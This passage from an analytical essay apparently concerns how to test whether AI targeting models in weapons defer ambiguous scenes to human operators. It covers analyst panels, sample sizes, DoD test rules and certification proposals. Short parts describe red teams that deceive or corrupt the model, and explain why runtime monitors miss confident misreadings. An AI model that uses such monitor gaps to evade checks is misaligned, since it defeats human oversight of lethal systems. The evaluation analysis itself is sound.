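For ambiguous scenes, testers need a panel of analysts and a rule for handling disagreement among them. Ten analysts could each interpret the scene without seeing the system's answer or one another's. If enough of them agree, the testers treat their interpretation as correct. If not, the correct answer is "I cannot tell", and a system that acts on the scene has failed to defer.

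Whether a weapon passes can depend on how many analysts must agree before a reading counts as correct. Suppose eight analysts say "bomb team", two say "repair crew", and the system acts on "bomb team". The system was right if the rule requires seven votes, but it should have deferred if the rule requires nine. The legal presumption of civilian status suggests requiring nearly unanimous agreement for any reading that permits an attack and less agreement for one that prevents it. Testers should settle the rule before they see any results, ideally with a lawyer.

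Panels also make mistakes. If analysts wrongly label one in 1,000 of the scenes that the system read correctly, a test with 300,000 scenes will record nearly 300 missed deferrals that never happened. To correct such errors, a second panel must review every apparent failure and a random sample of apparent successes. Reviewing only the failures would favour the supplier, because it could remove failures from the count but never add any.

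Even a careful panel can be wrong as a group, especially if its members learned from the same archive of bomb-laying clips as the model. Testers can avoid this by using staged scenes, where they know what the actors are doing, or footage of real events that someone followed up on the ground. But actors may not dig the way people do in real events, and people tend to follow up the cases that already looked suspicious.

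### Three hours of video

The calculation above holds only for independent scenes, and scenes from the same operation share the weather, terrain, sensor and often the people. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in less than three hours, but those frames would be nearly worthless for this test because they would all show the same road on the same evening.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of scenes by:

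1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of scenes from each operation, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 2,995 misread scenes come in groups of 30 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so they count as only 768 independent scenes. A perfect record would then show that m is below about 1 in 256, rather than 1 in 1,000.

Testers should therefore sample many operations and take a few scenes from each. They should also withhold whole operations from the developers, since a model trained on Monday's footage of a road has an unfair advantage when tested on Tuesday's. The supply of operations limits this approach, because a new weapon has none of its own and footage from other aircraft may differ in height, angle and sensor.

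### Controls against a false pass

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires testers to hold back independent test data that have nothing in common with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. These data must also include new kinds of examples. But each time developers learn a score and adjust the system, they learn a little about the test, so testers need new scenes for later rounds.

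Testers can check whether the system relies on the picture at all by running the same questions and briefings with blank frames and with frames from other places. It should defer nearly all the blank frames. When the frames are swapped, its answers should follow the new picture rather than the old briefing. If its confidence scores stay about the same, they depend mostly on the text. These controls are easy to run, and every test should include them. But they can't detect confident misreadings, because a model that mistakes a pipe for a rifle is still using the picture.

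The testers should also freeze the threshold before they open the test set. A threshold chosen afterwards fits the quirks of that set, and one chosen in good conditions may not carry over to bad ones, as the tests on food photographs showed. The testers must also freeze the prompt, the image size and the compression. The manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for other hardware, which is wise given how badly compression damaged one model's confidence scores. Even with a frozen threshold, the test will reveal that the threshold is wrong for fog only if the test set includes fog.

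### Opponents and updates

The sample-size calculation treats m as a fixed property of the system, but opponents who study the weapon can raise m by creating scenes that it confidently misreads. The remedy is a red team of testers who play the opponent. They should have their own copy of the system, a budget, and time to learn from failed attempts. The manual requires realistic combat testing of AI systems to include attacks of this kind, such as attempts to deceive a model or corrupt its data.

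A red team can report how much effort it took to fool the weapon each time. "Two people with painted carts fooled it within a day" would be more useful to a commander than a percentage, because real opponents choose how hard to try, so a rate measured in testing won't hold in war. Even the effort estimate becomes outdated as opponents share what works, and a team on a test range has less time and much less motivation than people whose lives depend on fooling the weapon.

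Developers create a similar problem when they update a model. The Department of Defense warns that retraining a model always changes its performance, and that developers generally can't predict how or by how much. Strictly, then, every update requires a new measurement of m.

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires tests to confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, so frequent updates are part of the plan. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that the directive does not define how large an update must be to require revalidation, or how often a retrained model must be reevaluated.

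The panel's labels describe the scenes and not the model, so testers can reuse them for each new version. With some computing, they can run 300,000 labelled scenes through it automatically. This works only until the developers have tuned so many versions against the same scenes that they have accidentally fitted the model to them. A programme with monthly updates would therefore need a steady supply of newly labelled operations.

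### Trials with people in them

Testing the software alone leaves out the operators who receive the cases it defers. Testers should put trained operators through full shifts, with realistic queues and deadlines, and include scenes that the software has misread and that the testers know how to read correctly. The testers can then record how many misreadings the operators approve, how long the operators take, and what the weapon does when they don't reply.

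The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives an example of how much ordinary safety reviews can miss at the boundary between people and software. An uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had already gone through its mandatory safety processes. Before its flight tests, experts analysed how people and the software would interact. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and found that some of the procedures for handing control between the person and the software were ambiguous.

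Operators know they are in a trial, and they may see more errors in a day than in months of service. An operator who has just caught five misreadings is alert for another. To measure how she performs when errors are rare, the testers would have to run long, uneventful trials, which cost more per error observed.

In silent running, the system travels on real operations and records what it would have done, while people make every decision. This is the most realistic test available before fielding, because the scenes come from the actual conflict. Its main weakness is that the human decisions it is compared with can be wrong. If the system and the soldiers both mistake repair workers for a bomb team, the record will show agreement. Reviewers must therefore check a sample of the agreements as well as every disagreement, and for many scenes nobody will ever learn what the men were doing. The test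 is also slow, since a unit that recorded 500 independent scenes a day would need 600 days to reach 300,000. It also doesn't show how the system would perform once opponents adapt to it, because they have no reason yet to adapt to a machine that never fires.

Logs from a fielded weapon can reveal changes that no earlier test included. The 2023 directive requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor it for changes in design or environment that call for more testing. The Department of Defense suggests keeping recording instruments, which it compares to an airliner's flight recorder, in the fielded system despite their weight and power demands. But a loitering munition destroys its recorder when it strikes, so it would have to transmit the record first, possibly through jamming. The strike may also destroy the evidence of what the target was. Even if a log shows that the weapon should have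 deferred and didn't, the people in the scene may already be dead by then.

### What American test rules require

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI has binding rules for the data, the testers and the reports, but it does not require anyone to test a model's confidence scores. Under the manual, test plans should include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", along with others suited to the mission. The manual uses the word "confidence" only for the confidence between the user and the system.

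Testers could adapt recall, one of the named measures, which is the share of actual positives that a system finds. If they treat each misreading as a positive and each deferral as a detection, recall is the share of misread scenes that the system defers, or 1 − m. An m of 1 in 1,000 is a recall of 99.9%. Precision is then the share of deferred scenes that the system had misread. But a supplier could comply with the manual by reporting recall for armoured vehicles and not for misreadings.

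The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. A VLM that writes its answers is generative AI, so its rules don't cover the kind of model this proposal depends on. The AI guidebook calls generative AI testing "still in its infancy".

That guidebook comes closest to a test of deferral in its advice on runtime assurance. In this design, a monitor checks a machine-learning model during use and switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative when it doesn't trust the model. The alternative can be a person. The Department of Defense tells testers to verify that:

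- the monitor can reliably identify when the model is and isn't dependable
- the switch happens in time and works
- the alternative does the job adequately in the cases it receives
- a human alternative has no problems with attention, fatigue, response time or bias

The four tests closely match the conditions that deferral has to meet, and a supplier who passed them all would have a strong case. But the advice gives no figure for "reliably", and it is guidance for testers rather than a condition of purchase.

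The checks it suggests for the monitor are also easier than recognizing that a model has misunderstood a scene. They include whether the input or output is unlike anything in the training data, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the answer. A confident misreading of three men with a pipe could pass all of these checks, because men, pipes and roads are common and the wrong answer may stay the same when the input changes slightly.

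For systems that a person supervises, the autonomy guidebook advises testing whether the system can detect anomalies and alert the operator, and whether the operator can respond.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international validation standards, which participating governments would write and revise through a voluntary consortium. Each government would test its own weapons, so it would not have to disclose sensitive details. The standards would include performance thresholds for changes of setting. An agreed limit on m would fit well among these thresholds. Self-testing is the weak point, because a government has reasons to pass a weapon it has already paid for.

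### Cummings's case for certification

Campaigners usually ask for meaningful human control, which many take to mean that a person approves or can stop each attack. In her Technology and Society article, Cummings argues that such control is often an illusion. She describes how, in 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors. People were in control throughout, but they had little time and poor information.

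Cummings would have people certify targets and weapons in advance, which she calls meaningful human certification. Senior officials would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers and the military would then certify, through rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. Manufacturers and the military services that buy from them would bear the burden of proof, and manufacturers would lose their legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

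For a weapon that defers to its operator, the strength of this proposal is that it doesn't rely on a hurried operator to make up for a bad design. Comparing the weapon and its operator with soldiers could also make the test much smaller. If soldiers wrongly attack one in 50 of the civilian objects they meet, a tester needs only 149 independent encounters with such objects, none ending in a wrongful attack, to show with 95% confidence that the weapon and its operator do better. The tester would also have to measure the soldiers' rate on the same scenes.

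A small test of that kind is a weak basis for certifying a fleet, because a weapon could pass it by doing better than soldiers on average and still always attack one kind of repair crew. Cummings also concedes that engineers don't know how to predict when an image-recognition model will misidentify something, or how well such systems will perform in unforeseen conditions. In 2019, she thought machine vision was far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets. Models have improved enormously since then, but the 2025 guidebooks describe the same difficulty with prediction.

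She made an exception for fixed, well-mapped targets. The Tomahawk cruise missile matches the ground below it to a stored map and, in her view, hits buildings more accurately than a pilot would. In such an attack, nearly all the judgment comes before launch. That judgment can still be wrong, as it was in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the bomb went where its operators sent it but they had the wrong coordinates.

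### A narrow, declared domain

If no test can include every scene, a supplier could validate the weapon for a few scenes. The Department of Defense recommends a version of this called task-based certification. Testers certify a system for specific tasks in limited operations and add more tasks as it performs well, much as a pilot earns ratings. They withhold certification for any task where the evidence is too weak.

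A declared domain for an anti-ship weapon might be two classes of warship, in a square of open sea 20 miles wide, by day, with at least six miles of visibility. The test would still need 2,995 misread scenes, because that number doesn't depend on the size of the domain. Finding them could take more scenes in total, since the model should make fewer errors there. But the sample would represent the domain better, because testers can plausibly photograph most kinds of ship that use that water, at most angles and in most kinds of daylight. They can't photograph everything people might do beside a road. Fewer encounters with civilian vessels might also justify a looser limit on m.

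The main objection is that the weapon must detect when it has left the domain, which may be as hard as the original problem. Simple instruments can check the time, position and visibility, but none can detect that a grey ferry of an unfamiliar design has entered the area. Only the model can do that, and if it mistakes the ferry for one of the two warships, it will not detect the change. The autonomy guidebook calls defining such safety boundaries and checking them in real time "a significant challenge".

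Testers would therefore need a third rate, the share of out-of-domain scenes in which the weapon acts. To show that this rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would again need 2,995 scenes without a failure. This time they would have no population to sample from, because there is no list of all the scenes outside the domain.

Supporters can reply that people could enforce the boundaries that the model can't. A commander could have a patrol aircraft check the square for civilian ships, warn other vessels to stay out, and set the weapon to shut down after an hour so that less can change while it is active. This could work fairly well at sea, though not on a public road.

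Commanders may also deliberately use the weapon outside its domain. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings until crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. If crews did the same with a validated model, the validation would no longer apply. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. It may perform badly in the tropics, and each adjustment that helps it pass in Europe can make its performance there worse.

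A manufacturer could build the map limits into the software so that the weapon won't arm outside them. A military that might need the weapon elsewhere in a crisis would probably insist on a way to change the limits.
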